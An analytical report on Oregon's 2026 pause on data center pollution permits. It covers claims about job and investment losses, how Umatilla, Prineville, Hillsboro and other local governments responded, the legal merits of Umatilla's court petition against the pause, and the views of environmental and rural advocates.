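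Companies tend to build data centers in places that are already growing, so some of the jobs that appear near them would have come anyway. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that data centers create local jobs, but fewer than industry advocates claim, and that estimates which ignore earlier growth overstate the effect. Local wages did not rise, while home prices went up by 2% to 5%. Brookings did not study Oregon's data centers in particular, but its findings are a reason to treat the larger totals with caution, especially PwC's.

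### Whether the work is postponed or lost

Kellogg said the pause would "eliminate" jobs, but it would do so only if companies cancel projects or move them to another state. If a project goes ahead after 1 July 2027, the same work happens later, and the delay will be much shorter than nine months for some applications.

Suppose a project needs 1,000 workers for two years (an invented example), and the pause moves its start from January to October 2027. Oregon still gets 2,000 worker-years of construction, but for nine months 1,000 people have to find other work or be unemployed, which adds up to 750 worker-years. If the company builds in Texas instead, Oregon loses all 2,000 worker-years and the permanent jobs.

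A delay can still do lasting damage to the workforce. An electrician who moves to Boise may not come back, and an apprentice who can't get enough hours may leave the trade. About 1,000 members of Local 48 are already out of work, so few electricians can count on finding work on another local project. But electricians were leaving before October, and Hillsboro's moratorium and the loss of enterprise zone tax breaks had already made new projects less likely, so it would be hard to tell how many later departures the permit pause caused.

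There is some reason to think companies might go elsewhere. At the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's first meeting, a speaker listed permitting certainty among the main things companies look for in a site, along with cheap power, land and tax incentives (*Data Center Advisory Committee Session 1*, 2026). The speaker also said hyperscale companies prioritize getting up and running quickly. According to the presentation, Oregon or the wider Northwest was the second- or third-largest data center market in the country, but Texas was building faster.

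Amazon also has reasons to wait. It already owns the land at Boardman, and moving the project would require a new site and power supply, which could easily take longer than nine months to secure. A company that has not yet bought land in Oregon has much less to lose by leaving.

Kellogg's "billions of dollars in planned investment" is plausible, since Verrus alone wanted to spend $5 billion in Salem before Kotek canceled the land sale. In their court petition against the pause, the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County cited more than $1.2 billion in private investment still under negotiation, OPB reported. They argued that the pause could drive this money away and that the projects could not proceed while it lasted. The second claim is almost certainly true for any project that needs a new DEQ permit, but it shows only that the investment would be delayed.

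Oregon would be much more likely to lose projects outright if the Legislature followed the pause with a three-year moratorium. The first buildings at Abilene had power within a year of groundbreaking, so a company that gave up on Oregon could have a data center running in another state well before the moratorium ended.

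## How local governments in the data center hubs responded

If data center companies leave Oregon for other states, the towns that host them will have to replace the lost revenue. The city council of Umatilla, a small city on the Columbia River where Amazon has one of its hyperscale complexes, declared a state of emergency on 20 October, a week after the permit pause became public and before it was clear whether any company would leave. Hillsboro, which had stopped taking data center applications in July, welcomed the slowdown.

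### Umatilla's emergency declaration

Umatilla's city council declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss", according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). Cities usually declare emergencies after a fire or flood, to spend money quickly and ask the state for help, but Umatilla was objecting to the state's own action. Councilors hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse her order, win over other data center towns, or serve as a first step toward legal action.

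The declaration has little legal force against the pause, because a city council can't issue DEQ's permits or overrule the governor's instructions to a state agency. The declaration could still put the city's claims of harm on record and attract attention, and it did get national press coverage. About three weeks later, the city and Umatilla County asked a court to restart the permits.

In a report to the council quoted by OPB, city manager Dave Stockdale wrote that Umatilla should be free to act before companies dropped their investments and residents lost jobs or essential services. He had to argue for acting early because the city had not yet lost anything. Megaw (2026) pointed out in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* that the emergency declaration does not mean Umatilla faces an immediate budget shortfall. Stockdale also ruled out bankruptcy,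 according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban*.

The city warned that delays in expected revenue could affect the county and the local school, fire and hospital districts as well as its own budget, and that the effects could last two years or longer.

Three residents spoke at the meeting. One supported the declaration and two had concerns about data centers. One of those two, Mary Cahill, wondered whether Umatilla had come to rely too much on the industry's money and said she was concerned about "how much money we've been spending". City staff replied, in effect, that data centers bring in revenue and do not cost the city money. That doesn't really answer Cahill, since a town can profit from an industry and still depend on it too much. The emergency declaration is some evidence that she was right about the dependence.

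Three speakers are too few to show what the town thinks, and OPB noted that public meetings in eastern Oregon generally draw few people. Residents may well be less supportive of the industry than their council is. In DHM's July poll, more than 70% of voters in every part of the state opposed tax breaks for data centers.

Kotek's office defended the pause, saying she had acted within DEQ's administrative authority because Oregonians expect "thoughtful, responsible decisions about data center development". The published part of the statement does not mention local revenue.

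### How data centers pay a city

A data center in an enterprise zone may become one of a city's main sources of money even if it pays no property tax on its buildings and equipment for years. Much of this money comes from deals the company negotiates with local officials.

In Umatilla, the city and the county jointly sponsor the enterprise zone, so both have a say in its tax breaks. When the data center company Sabey applied for a long-term tax break on a new campus of about 60 acres, the county board had two agreements to consider, one setting the terms of the tax break and the other dividing Sabey's payments between the county and the city (Umatilla County's *Enterprise Zone Agreement*). Amazon has similar arrangements. A staff note to the city council on a 2022 deal for one of Amazon's sites described a partnership of more than ten years (City of Umatilla's *Agenda Packet* (2022)).

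Cities also collect fees from power companies for the use of city streets, and those fees rise as data centers use more power. In Prineville, where Meta and Apple have large campuses, revenue from the fees grew from about $430,000 in 2011 to nearly $11 million, according to the Bend Source, a newspaper in central Oregon. That is almost three times what the city collects in property tax.

Developers also pay for public works. Meta and Apple funded an underground water storage system in Prineville. It holds about a year's supply and eases the strain that their data centers put on the town's water on hot days. Umatilla expects about $12 million in developer-funded water improvements. Such projects may be worth less to residents than they cost, because a town may need them mainly to serve the data centers.

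Finally, the tax breaks expire. Meta's first one in Prineville ends in 2027, and city manager Steve Forrester told the governor's advisory committee that the city's property tax revenue would then roughly double. Based on the figures above, that is nearly $4 million more a year. The permit pause puts the next round of growth at risk, but it doesn't threaten this money or the electricity fees, since existing data centers can keep running.

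### The police station bond

Umatilla has found another way to get money from companies that receive tax breaks. In November 2025, voters approved a bond of up to $19.8 million for a new police station to replace the old triple-wide mobile home that officers work out of. Companies with enterprise zone tax breaks, including Amazon and Sabey, pay 93.5% of the cost, according to the city. The city could not have collected this money from them to repay an ordinary loan.

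The companies' recent tax agreements contain a "future bonding" clause, according to Citizen Portal's *Council directs staff to prepare Nov. ballot measure and conditional resident credit* (2025), an automated summary of a council meeting. If voters approve a bond, the clause requires the company to pay its share as if it had no tax break. This gives a city a strong incentive to fund buildings through bonds, because residents pay only a small fraction of the price of a new police station.

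To reduce the remaining cost for residents, the council also authorized a "public safety center credit" for residential accounts in August 2025, to take effect if the bond passed (City of Umatilla, *City Council Recap*, 2025). The city now expects industrial developers to help pay for the credit, and Megaw reports that the pause could delay that money.

The city estimated that the median homeowner would pay about $35 a year toward the bond. Together, everyone except the enterprise zone companies pays 6.5% of the total, or about $1.3 million over 20 years, roughly $64,000 a year before interest. If the pause eliminated the credit, a typical household would lose less than $3 a month. The pause should not affect the companies' much larger share, because it depends on property they already own.

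### What a delay or a cancellation would cost Umatilla

The city's general estimate includes larger losses. On 20 October, officials said the pause would cost Umatilla $2.5 million a year in payments, the $12 million in water works, and other contributions from data centers, OPB reported. The annual payments would cover the price of the new police station in about eight years.

How bad this is depends on whether the projects are delayed or never built. Suppose the expected payments would have started now and lasted at least ten years (the duration is an assumption, not the city's figure).

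| | On schedule | One year late | Never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to the city over ten years | $25 million | $22.5 million | $0 |
| Developer-funded water works | $12 million | $12 million, a year late | $0 |
| Loss compared with the schedule | None | $2.5 million | $37 million |

Cancellation would cost about 15 times as much as a one-year delay, so a 7% chance of losing the projects would cost as much on average as a certain one-year delay. This partly explains why the city is alarmed by a pause that is due to last less than nine months.

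Both losses could be smaller than the figures in the table. If a tax deal runs for a fixed number of years from the day a data center opens, a one-year delay would also move the last payment back a year, so the city would eventually get all its money. If the projects never came, the city would not need any part of the water works meant for them, and it might attract another business to the land.

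Umatilla's claim that the effects could last two years or longer is harder to assess. The pause alone should delay a permit by roughly nine months at most. Stockdale acknowledged that the delay would be shorter for applications that had not yet reached the public comment stage, which may include some of the four projects planned in Umatilla. The city may be counting the time it takes to build a data center and collect the first payment, or expecting the Legislature to follow the pause with a moratorium.

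### Morrow County and the other eastern hubs

Officials in eastern and central Oregon also objected, telling OPB that they felt blindsided and were worried about lost revenue. The Umatilla County commissioners voted unanimously to seek legal advice on Kotek's order and later joined the city of Umatilla in court.

A month earlier, officials in neighboring Morrow County had expected the state-land pause to have little effect, because none of the projects planned near Boardman seemed to involve state land. David Sykes, the commission chair, would not tell Sierra whether he wanted more data centers, but later said they could go ahead if they went through the proper channels.

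They were probably right about that order, but a month later Kotek turned to pollution permits instead. Amazon's new Boardman site is among the projects the pause could delay the most, because its draft air permit was already open for public comment.

Morrow County has a lot of data center development at stake. By April, it had approved ten data center campuses, each with four or five buildings, and was reviewing an application for another, according to a presentation by its planning director, Mabbott (2026). The county has also zoned areas of 1,300 and 300 acres near Boardman for data centers, and Mabbott listed "numerous potential future sites." Some data centers need no discretionary approval from the county. Others go through an administrative review, in which the county checks the plans against set criteria for things like roads and utilities, but neither route replaces a DEQ permit.

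Hermiston, a few miles south of Umatilla, had also been preparing for growth. In August 2025 its council adopted findings in favor of adding 810 acres to the city's urban growth boundary for hyperscale campuses, according to Citizen Portal's *Hermiston council adopts findings to expand urban growth boundary* (2025), another automated summary. Oregon law restricts urban development outside that boundary. The pause doesn't stop a city from moving its boundary, but the new land is worth less to developers if they can't get permits to build there.

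Google's campus in The Dalles used five times as much water in 2024 as Meta's in Prineville, though it is only a quarter of the size, according to research that the Bend Source cited. The Prineville campus, which cools its computers mainly with outside air, used about 70 million gallons, so Google's used roughly 350 million. A further expansion in The Dalles is therefore more likely to be affected by the water part of Kotek's order as well as the air part.

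### Prineville wants more data centers on better terms

Before the pause, Prineville's leaders wanted more data centers and expected to negotiate better terms for the city. Steve Uffelman, a longtime councilor who became acting mayor in June, told the Bend Source in the summer that several companies were "looking seriously" at the city. He and other leaders agreed they probably would not offer a full property tax exemption again.

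Prineville officials credit data centers with rescuing the local economy. Unemployment in the area reached 20% when the timber industry crashed, and is now 6%. A city study found that data centers employ about 700 people, a majority of the new jobs in Prineville since 2008. Some of that recovery would have happened anyway, since unemployment fell almost everywhere after the 2008 recession. But 700 jobs is a lot for a small city, and Prineville would not otherwise have the revenue from the data centers' electricity fees.

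On paper, the city, the county, the schools and other local bodies in Crook County, which includes Prineville, are giving up more than $130 million this year in tax breaks for data centers. Forrester told the committee that the comparison is misleading: "If they weren't here, we'd have nothing to give away." This is a fair reply if the companies would have gone elsewhere without the full tax break, but if a smaller one would have been enough, Prineville gave away more than it needed to. The city plans to offer less next time, which suggests that its leaders think companies will now accept less.

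Julie Thompson, a candidate for county commissioner, opposed new data centers because of their water and power use, and said everyone she had talked to agreed. Karl Wilkerson, who owns a diner in Prineville with his wife, said growth had pushed up house prices and the wages he has to pay.

A nine-month pause may not hurt Prineville much. The city has run out of industrial sites larger than 50 acres, the kind a data center needs, and its study recommends adding 755 acres of industrial land. Adding that land requires changing the urban growth boundary, which the city can work on while DEQ's permits are on hold. A three-year moratorium would hurt more, because it could outlast the current rush to build.

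### Hillsboro's own moratorium

Hillsboro officials have embraced the push to slow and regulate data centers, OPB reported. They had less reason than Umatilla officials to be surprised by the state's pause, because their city council had asked staff in April to look at ways to pause data center development and had unanimously adopted a 120-day moratorium on 27 July.

Hillsboro's moratorium stops the city from accepting land-use applications for new or expanded data centers and battery storage facilities, but only where one of these is a "primary use" of the site. The city defines a primary use as one that accounts for more than 20% of the floor space, original construction value, or electrical capacity, or for more than 20 megawatts of that capacity. This excludes factories and offices with ordinary server rooms. The definition also avoids a problem that Oregon Business & Industry had complained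 about in the state's tax bill, which did not define a data center.

Hillsboro Mayor Beach Pace said the city gave only a day's notice of the meeting so that companies could not rush in applications first. Most people who testified supported the moratorium, according to *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026). Opponents included two business groups and three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers. The Washington County Chamber of Commerce argued that the city should let Governor Kotek's advisory committee finish its work first. Kotek ordered the permit pause in October without waiting for the committee's final report.

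Portland General Electric, the local electric utility, objected to the part about batteries, saying they help keep the power supply reliable. Councilors accepted that batteries and data centers are different but wanted time to study both.

Hillsboro's legal findings identify enough questions about data centers to justify studying the matter, but they "do not conclude" that data centers harm the city's environment or economy, according to the city's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026). The city still wants to allow data centers where they help local manufacturers and other employers that pay a living wage. It has made its work on data centers such a priority that it expects some changes to its housing rules to take longer.

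Hillsboro's new rules come in two stages. In October, the city council unanimously approved zoning changes that govern where data centers can go and how they must seek approval. The second stage, planned for winter and spring, covers design and may include building heights, buffers and green building requirements. The city wants to complete its own studies first so that the rules can survive a legal challenge, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026). The city also plans to revise its enterprise zone policy and its community service fee.

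That schedule ran longer than the moratorium's 120 days. The moratorium was due to expire on 24 November, and the council scheduled a vote for 17 November on extending it by up to six months, according to Focal News' *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). It is unclear how the council voted. A full extension would last until late May 2027, about five weeks before the permit pause ends. Without an extension, companies could apply again under the October zoning rules, though most large projects would still be waiting for DEQ.

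Hillsboro's moratorium does not affect projects that had already applied. In July, at least seven data center sites were under construction or moving through the permit process, and any that still need a DEQ permit now have to wait because of the state's pause.

### State rules on local moratoriums

Oregon limits how cities and counties can stop development. They must give 45 days' notice of a public hearing and a vote, and a moratorium lasts 120 days unless they extend it, according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. The 45 days probably refer to formal notice to the state, since Hillsboro surprised developers with a meeting called a day ahead.

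Sources differ on how long an extension can last. Bartholomew gives 120 days, while Hillsboro's notices and Focal News give six months. Six months is more likely to be right, since the city has repeated it in several documents and planned its work around it.

Kotek's order did not follow this procedure. It lasts 265 days, more than twice the first term of a local moratorium, and she issued it without public notice or a hearing. That does not make the order unlawful, because the rules for cities and counties don't apply to a governor's instructions to a state agency. But a city that wanted the same result would have had to notify the public first and explain its reasons, which makes the complaint from eastern Oregon easier to understand.

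Other local governments took a range of positions in 2026, and several of them had no large project to stop.

| Place | What it did |
|---|---|
| Salem | Adopted a moratorium by early August |
| Woodburn | Adopted a 120-day moratorium on 14 September |
| Clackamas County | Planned an August vote on a moratorium |
| Washington County | Declined to adopt a formal moratorium for now |
| Beaverton | Passed a resolution in favor of a ban, without a formal moratorium |
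| Tigard | Told staff to stop work on the issue |
| Hood River | Passed a moratorium resolution in April and renewed it in November |
| North Plains | Told staff to start work on a permanent ban |

Woodburn's moratorium stops the city from accepting, reviewing or approving data center proposals but does not affect other industries, according to the City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Clackamas County had received no land-use applications for data centers when its commissioners took up a moratorium (OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026)). In Beaverton and Tigard, developers were already unlikely to find room for a large data center.

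Hood River is the clearest case of a city restricting data centers when it had none. A standard data center needs about 40 acres, and no commercial or industrial site in the city could hold one, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. Councilor Anna Cavalieri voted in April to go ahead with the moratorium but called it "a solution looking for a problem". The resolution was due to expire at the end of 2026. The council has now renewed it, though it is largely symbolic, according to Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*.

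The council of North Plains, a small city near Hillsboro, has voted unanimously to begin the process of permanently banning data centers. The city had earlier considered setting aside 100 acres for them to raise tax revenue but dropped the plan after residents fought a major expansion of its urban growth boundary. A permanent ban takes longer than a moratorium because it requires public hearings and a change to the city's land-use code. Some Oregon cities already exclude data centers through their codes, and those bans will stand whatever happens to Kotek's order in July.

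### Why the hubs disagree

Eastern Oregon is usually said to need data centers in a way the Portland area does not. In March, when legislators were debating a pause on tax breaks, Alexandra Ring of the League of Oregon Cities warned of "a disparate impact on communities east of the Cascades" and named Prineville, Hermiston and Redmond. Senator Mike McLane, who represents several eastern counties, said data centers might seem a nuisance in Washington County but not in Crook, Morrow or Umatilla counties, KTVZ reported.

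The availability of land explains part of the difference. Data centers occupy 429 acres in Hillsboro, about 8% of its main industrial area, according to Daily Tidings' *Hillsboro Data Centers Face New Scrutiny Over Millions in Oregon Tax Breaks*. Industrial land there is scarce, and a factory on the same site would usually employ far more people. Near Boardman, where the county could zone 1,300 acres at once, a data center is less likely to displace another large employer.

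Because Oregon redistributes local education taxes, the Crook County School District's budget depends only loosely on the taxes that local data centers avoid. Those exemptions cost $29 million in school taxes in 2024, the second-highest total for any district in the state. Schools across Oregon share that loss, while Prineville keeps its electricity fees and its new water system. A tax break can therefore be a good deal for the town that grants it even if it is a poor one for the state as a whole. The advisory committee's proposal for a standard payment to schools would narrow this gap between local and statewide interests.

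But some communities in the east have also opposed data centers. In the spring, hundreds of people came to a council meeting in La Pine, south of Bend, to oppose a data center, and the council later rejected the project. In 2025 developers withdrew a plan for Christmas Valley, a small town 100 miles southeast of Bend, after the county's planning commissioners voted against it. Mickey Killingsworth, a sheep farmer and treasurer of the Jefferson County Farm Bureau, told the Bend Source, "We're not like Prineville. We don't support data centers."

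A better predictor of a town's response may be whether it already relies partly on data center revenue and has room for more data centers. Umatilla and Prineville have both the revenue and the land. Hillsboro has many data centers but little spare land, and it has other industries to rely on. La Pine and Christmas Valley had land but no existing revenue, so residents were weighing promised benefits against water use, noise and change. If this is right, opposition to the permit pause will stay strongest in the few places that have already built the most, and those places have too few voters to decide a statewide vote.

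## The court petition to restart permitting

On 11 November 2026 the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County petitioned a state circuit court to make DEQ resume processing data center permits, OPB reported. As of early December, news outlets do not appear to have reported a reply from the state, a hearing date or a ruling.

The city had prepared for the petition three weeks earlier, when five of six councilors supported a resolution declaring an emergency and requesting "immediate reconsideration" of Kotek's order. The resolution also authorized the city manager to work with other governments and lawyers on "appropriate administrative and judicial remedies", according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Heatmap knew of no other local government that had threatened to sue over a statewide pause on data center permits, so a judge may have few similar cases to rely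 on.

OPB named only the city and county as petitioners. The absence of data center companies is a little odd, since they file most of the applications the pause affects, and an applicant could more easily show harm. In October Amazon promised to "continue to advocate for policies that protect communities", OPB reported, which sounds more like lobbying than litigation. The company may not want to fight the governor in court over a nine-month pause when a possible three-year moratorium is coming before the Legislature.

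### The argument that the pause is unlawful

The city and county argue that Kotek overstepped her authority. DEQ has rules for handling permit applications, and Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of them when she ordered the pause. The petitioners conclude that the rules still apply and that DEQ must keep considering each application on its merits. Instead, DEQ is withholding permits from every new or expanding data center, regardless of how much it would pollute. They call this a "categorical suspension" and want a judge to end it.

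There is little doubt that Kotek left the rules unchanged. She sent a letter to DEQ's director, but changing the rules would normally require a vote of the Environmental Quality Commission, the board that adopts them. The letter also supports the charge that the pause is categorical, because Kotek's reason for it, that she wanted time to study her committee's advice and change the law, applies equally to a data center with the cleanest generators on the market.

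The petition's argument is weakest on timing, because a rule that requires DEQ to judge applications on their merits does not necessarily require it to do so by a certain date. If the rules set no deadline, the state can answer that DEQ will judge every application on its merits after 1 July. The petitioners would then have to show that the delay itself is unlawful.

### The governor's authority over DEQ

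In October, before the petition, Kotek's office defended the pause as a step "within the agency's administrative authority", OPB reported. This is the closest thing to a public legal defense, since DEQ has declined to comment on the petition. The phrase refers to the agency's authority rather than the governor's, which may indicate how the state's lawyers will argue. DEQ has always decided how to use its staff and which applications to handle first, and a governor can tell an agency what to prioritize.

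This argument has some merit. DEQ was behind on its permits long before October, and few people would say it broke the law whenever it worked on a paper mill's permit before a data center's. But the pause does more than put data centers at the back of the queue, because DEQ will hold a finished draft until July even if its staff have time to process it.

Kotek's earlier statements are awkward for her. In August the Oregon Governor's Office conceded that the state could not impose a moratorium, and in September she said the state-land pause was as close to one as she could come with the tools she had, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). In October she ordered a pause on data center permits, which was much closer to a moratorium.

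These positions can be reconciled, because a moratorium bans development itself, whereas the pause only withholds DEQ's permits. The city and county can reply that this difference is mostly formal, since companies can't build most large data centers without the permits. Either way, a judge is unlikely to give much weight to the governor's remarks about her powers, because they don't change what the law allows.

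The pause on state land is easier to defend than the pause on pollution permits, because Oregon owns the land and an owner can generally decline to sell or lease. A company applying for a pollution permit often already owns its site and is asking the state to apply its published rules. Based on the arguments made public so far, the petitioners seem to have a somewhat stronger case than the state on whether a governor can stop a whole category of permits by letter.

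### What a court could order

OPB did not say which statute the petitioners rely on or which county's court they chose. The most likely basis is ORS 183.490, part of Oregon's Administrative Procedures Act, which governs how state agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them. It lets a court compel an agency to act if the agency has "unlawfully refused to act or make a decision or unreasonably delayed", according to Justia's *Section 183.490* (2015). The city and county might instead have asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty.

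The case may be before a judge in Umatilla County. An older version of the Act, quoted in the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Wyers v. Dressler* (1979), let petitioners file in either their home county or Marion County, which includes Salem. A judge heard such cases without a jury.

The Act offers three main ways to challenge the pause.

| Claim | What the petitioners would have to show | What a judge could order |
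|---|---|---|
| Unlawful refusal (ORS 183.490) | The law requires DEQ to decide these applications, and it has refused | DEQ must decide them |
| Unreasonable delay (ORS 183.490) | DEQ is taking longer than it reasonably should | DEQ must work faster |
| Review of an order (ORS 183.484) | The pause is a final order, it harms them, and it is unlawful | The pause no longer applies, among other remedies |

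A claim of unlawful refusal would be more useful to the petitioners than one of unreasonable delay. In *Bay River v. Environmental Quality Commission* (1976), the Court of Appeals held that a judge who finds unreasonable delay can only tell the agency to proceed "with greater alacrity", according to Public.Law's *ORS 183.490*. DEQ would struggle to obey such an order while holding finished drafts until July, but a judge could give the agency a lot of flexibility on timing.

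ORS 183.490 also doesn't set the number of days after which a delay becomes unreasonable. The federal Clean Air Act gives regulators 18 months to decide on a Title V permit, but no Oregon data center has one. The state can argue that a hold of at most 265 days is modest for an agency that already had a backlog. The city and county can answer that a delay is easier to excuse when staff are busy than when the governor has told them to stop.

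A recent case against DEQ gives the petitioners some encouragement. A petitioner named Hayes claimed that DEQ had unlawfully failed to adopt a plan to limit fecal bacteria in the Tillamook Bay watershed as a formal rule. A trial court dismissed the claim, but the Oregon Court of Appeals (2024) revived it under ORS 183.490. Hayes had identified a specific action that the law allegedly required DEQ to take, and Umatilla would need to identify a similar legal duty to decide permits.

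Hayes lost on other points that could also weaken Umatilla's case. The appeals court held that the trial court had no power to hear a separate request for a declaration about the law, because the Administrative Procedures Act was the only route. A broad claim that Kotek exceeded her powers could fail for the same reason. The court also found that the DEQ order in that case was not a "final order". If a judge took the same view of Kotek's letter, the petitioners could not challenge it directly and would have to rely on DEQ's failure to act.

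In a case that reached the Oregon Court of Appeals (1997), a state agency argued that ORS 183.490 covers only inaction, and that anyone who objects to an agency's action must go to court within 60 days. The permit pause involves both action and inaction, since Kotek and DEQ made a decision that keeps DEQ from acting.

The petitioners should have met the filing deadline. LegalFix's *OR Rev Stat § 183.484* (2019) allows 60 days from the date the agency delivers or mails its order, and they filed 33 days after Kotek's letter. If the letter counts as an order and the 60 days began that day, others have until about 8 December to challenge it.

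### The $1.2 billion and the claim of harm

The city and county told the court that the pause threatens to drive away more than $1.2 billion in "additional private investment" that companies are still negotiating. One reason they cited this figure is probably that ORS 183.484 requires petitioners to state facts showing how an agency's order adversely affects them.

An October article by Udinmwen gave a larger figure in its headline, which said $5 billion in private funding was at risk. That figure may be larger because it includes projects already in progress. The $1.2 billion covers only investment still under negotiation, and the word "additional" suggests that it excludes those projects. OPB's account of the petition does not list the deals behind the $1.2 billion, so that figure is hard to check.

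Neither figure is money that the city or county would receive. Companies spend most of it on buildings, computers and power equipment, much of which comes from elsewhere. The city estimates its losses at $2.5 million a year plus $12 million in water works. That estimate is far smaller but probably more useful in court, because the money would have gone to one of the petitioners. The state can point out that, according to Heatmap News, city staff told councilors in October that budget reserves were healthy.

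Permitting is only partly frozen, since DEQ is still working on drafts. This further weakens the petitioners' claim of harm, in which they wrote that the investment "cannot proceed while data-center permitting is frozen". DEQ could tell the judge that it is already doing much of what the petitioners want.

The effect on each project depends on how far along it is. Megaw says one of Umatilla's four planned data centers is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is halfway, and two are still under contract. The two under contract may not have applied to DEQ yet. If so, the pause won't delay them unless their drafts are ready before July. The most advanced project could lose several months, because a company can't start building with only a finished draft.

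Amazon's new Boardman site, the clearest example of delay, is outside the case. It is in Morrow County, and OPB named neither the county nor Amazon among the petitioners.

The city and county have a better argument about cancellation. A company that is still negotiating can walk away at any time, and it may care less about when DEQ finishes a draft than about whether Oregon will let it build. But lifting the pause would remove only part of the uncertainty. The Legislature could still pass a moratorium in 2027, and new data centers have been unable to get enterprise zone tax breaks since June. To prove its case, Umatilla would need evidence that the permit pause itself is deterring investors, such as a letter from a company that has suspended talks because of it.

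### What a ruling would change before 1 July 2027

If the city and county win, DEQ would probably have to publish its finished drafts for comment and then decide on them, but it would not have to approve them. A judge can order an agency to use its discretion when the law requires it to, according to FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 183 § 183.486*, but that is different from telling the agency what to decide. It is unclear whether an order would cover the whole state or only projects in Umatilla County.

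The benefit to companies would shrink with every month the case took. Assuming again that DEQ needs three months to take comments and decide, a company with a finished draft would get its decision around 1 October 2027 if the pause ran its full course.

| Date a court order takes effect | Decision on a finished draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 4 months |
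| 1 May 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 2 months |

The state could appeal and ask for the pause to stay in force during the appeal. The pause ends 232 days after the petition, so the case could easily outlast it. A court might then dismiss the case as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer change anything.

The petitioners object that nobody changed DEQ's rules, but a victory on that ground alone might not last long, because Kotek's administration could continue the pause with a temporary rule. Oregon agencies can adopt temporary rules for up to 180 days without the usual notice if they find that waiting would seriously harm the public interest. One that took effect on 2 January 2027 could last until 1 July. The state would have to defend its finding of harm, which could be difficult for projects that meet every pollution limit.

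If the state wins, DEQ would carry on as it is now until July. After that, Kotek could extend the pause with much less legal risk if lawmakers missed her deadline, and future governors could try similar letters on other industries. If the state loses, Kotek would find it very hard to extend the pause by letter, and developers could expect DEQ to issue permits after 1 July unless the Legislature or a new rule stopped it.

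## Environmental and rural advocates

The environmental and rural groups that had campaigned for a halt on permits had asked for one lasting three years, and they wanted the Legislature to write it into law. The pause was set to last nine months, and Umatilla wanted a judge to end it sooner.

### The September rally

On 8 September, at the rally outside the Capitol in Salem where Kotek announced the state-land pause, the groups called for a three-year moratorium on new and expanding large data centers. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group that helped organize the rally, reported that hundreds of people came in *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026) put the crowd at roughly 100, which is probably closer, since organizers tend to overestimate crowds. The other organizers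 included Oregon Rural Action and Columbia Riverkeeper, which campaigns to protect the Columbia River. Four Democratic legislators plan to propose the moratorium as the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which all three groups back.

The speakers came from both sides of the Cascades. Jacob Roloff, a farmer from Washington County, ran the event, and Jim Doherty, the Morrow County rancher who is unimpressed by Amazon's gifts, spoke. Doherty is a Republican who lost a primary for a state House seat this year. He told OPB reporter Sierra that the issue was uniting rural and urban Oregon, and predicted that by November 80% of people "on both sides" would call it the most salient one in the state. DHM's July polling doesn't show that level of agreement. Only about half of Republicans said they wanted a halt, and people who oppose data centers don't necessarily consider them the most important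 issue.

The groups gave different reasons for wanting a moratorium. Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition said rural communities had not been able to update their land-use codes and needed time that "only the state" could give them. This is a good argument for a pause longer than nine months, because a small county with very few planners may need to hold hearings and rewrite its code. Kelly Campbell, Columbia Riverkeeper's policy director, said data centers along the river threatened salmon recovery and the state's clean energy goals, and that a moratorium would let Oregon develop strong regulations first. Her group's February report surveyed the industry's growth in Oregon and Washington county by county (Columbia Riverkeeper (2026)).

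Kotek told the crowd she supported a moratorium until data center development was "done on our terms", but she did not endorse the three-year length. Some people shouted for her to declare a state of emergency to stop construction. Six weeks later, Umatilla declared an emergency over a possible halt to building.

### Oregon Rural Action and Kotek's letter

Oregon Rural Action obtained Kotek's letter to DEQ and shared it widely, so many Oregonians first heard of the pause from a group that wanted her to go further.

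Kaleb Lay, its policy director, welcomed the order. He told OPB that data center development would pause until the Legislature had a chance to act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be". DEQ is still drafting permits, so the halt is less complete than the group may have expected.

"Pausing permits is not enough," Lay said. He wanted new laws on the industry's water and electricity use, transparency and non-disclosure agreements. His group's evidence supports this point, because most of the harm it describes comes from data centers that already have permits.

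The first reports on the order, by OPB and The Corvallis Advocate, quoted no other advocacy group and did not mention Columbia Riverkeeper, the Sierra Club or the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, which represents household utility customers. Columbia Riverkeeper would presumably approve of the pause, since Kotek's stated reason for it, making room for new rules, is close to the one Campbell gave at the rally.

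The land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon had already sued Hillsboro over data centers in June, together with farmers, businesses and local leaders. They alleged that the city and Washington County had improperly issued key approvals. 1000 Friends also wants Hillsboro to stop giving the industry public money. The permit pause does not settle that dispute, which concerns decisions by local governments, not DEQ.

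### Exhaust from backup generators

The best evidence on air pollution comes from Ehrlich, who used DEQ's permits to estimate what would happen if the whole Lower Umatilla Basin lost power. Each hour, the backup generators at Amazon's data centers there would produce as much diesel pollution as 38,000 semi-trucks driving, and about twice as much pollution as all the cars and trucks on Oregon's roads. Regulators and industry analysts checked the estimates. DEQ had not done this modeling, although Washington's regulators do it for data center clusters in that state.

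Amazon spokesperson Adrienne Talbot objected to the scenario, saying that the Umatilla Electric Cooperative had never lost power across its entire territory in 89 years and that such an outage would be "extraordinarily rare" anywhere in the country. Two weeks later, a wildfire cut power to the whole territory of a neighboring utility, the Oregon Trail Electric Cooperative, for about an hour. That outage makes Umatilla's 89-year record less reassuring, though it doesn't make a blackout there likely. If a smaller outage caused only half the generators to run, they would still pollute as much as 19,000 trucks.

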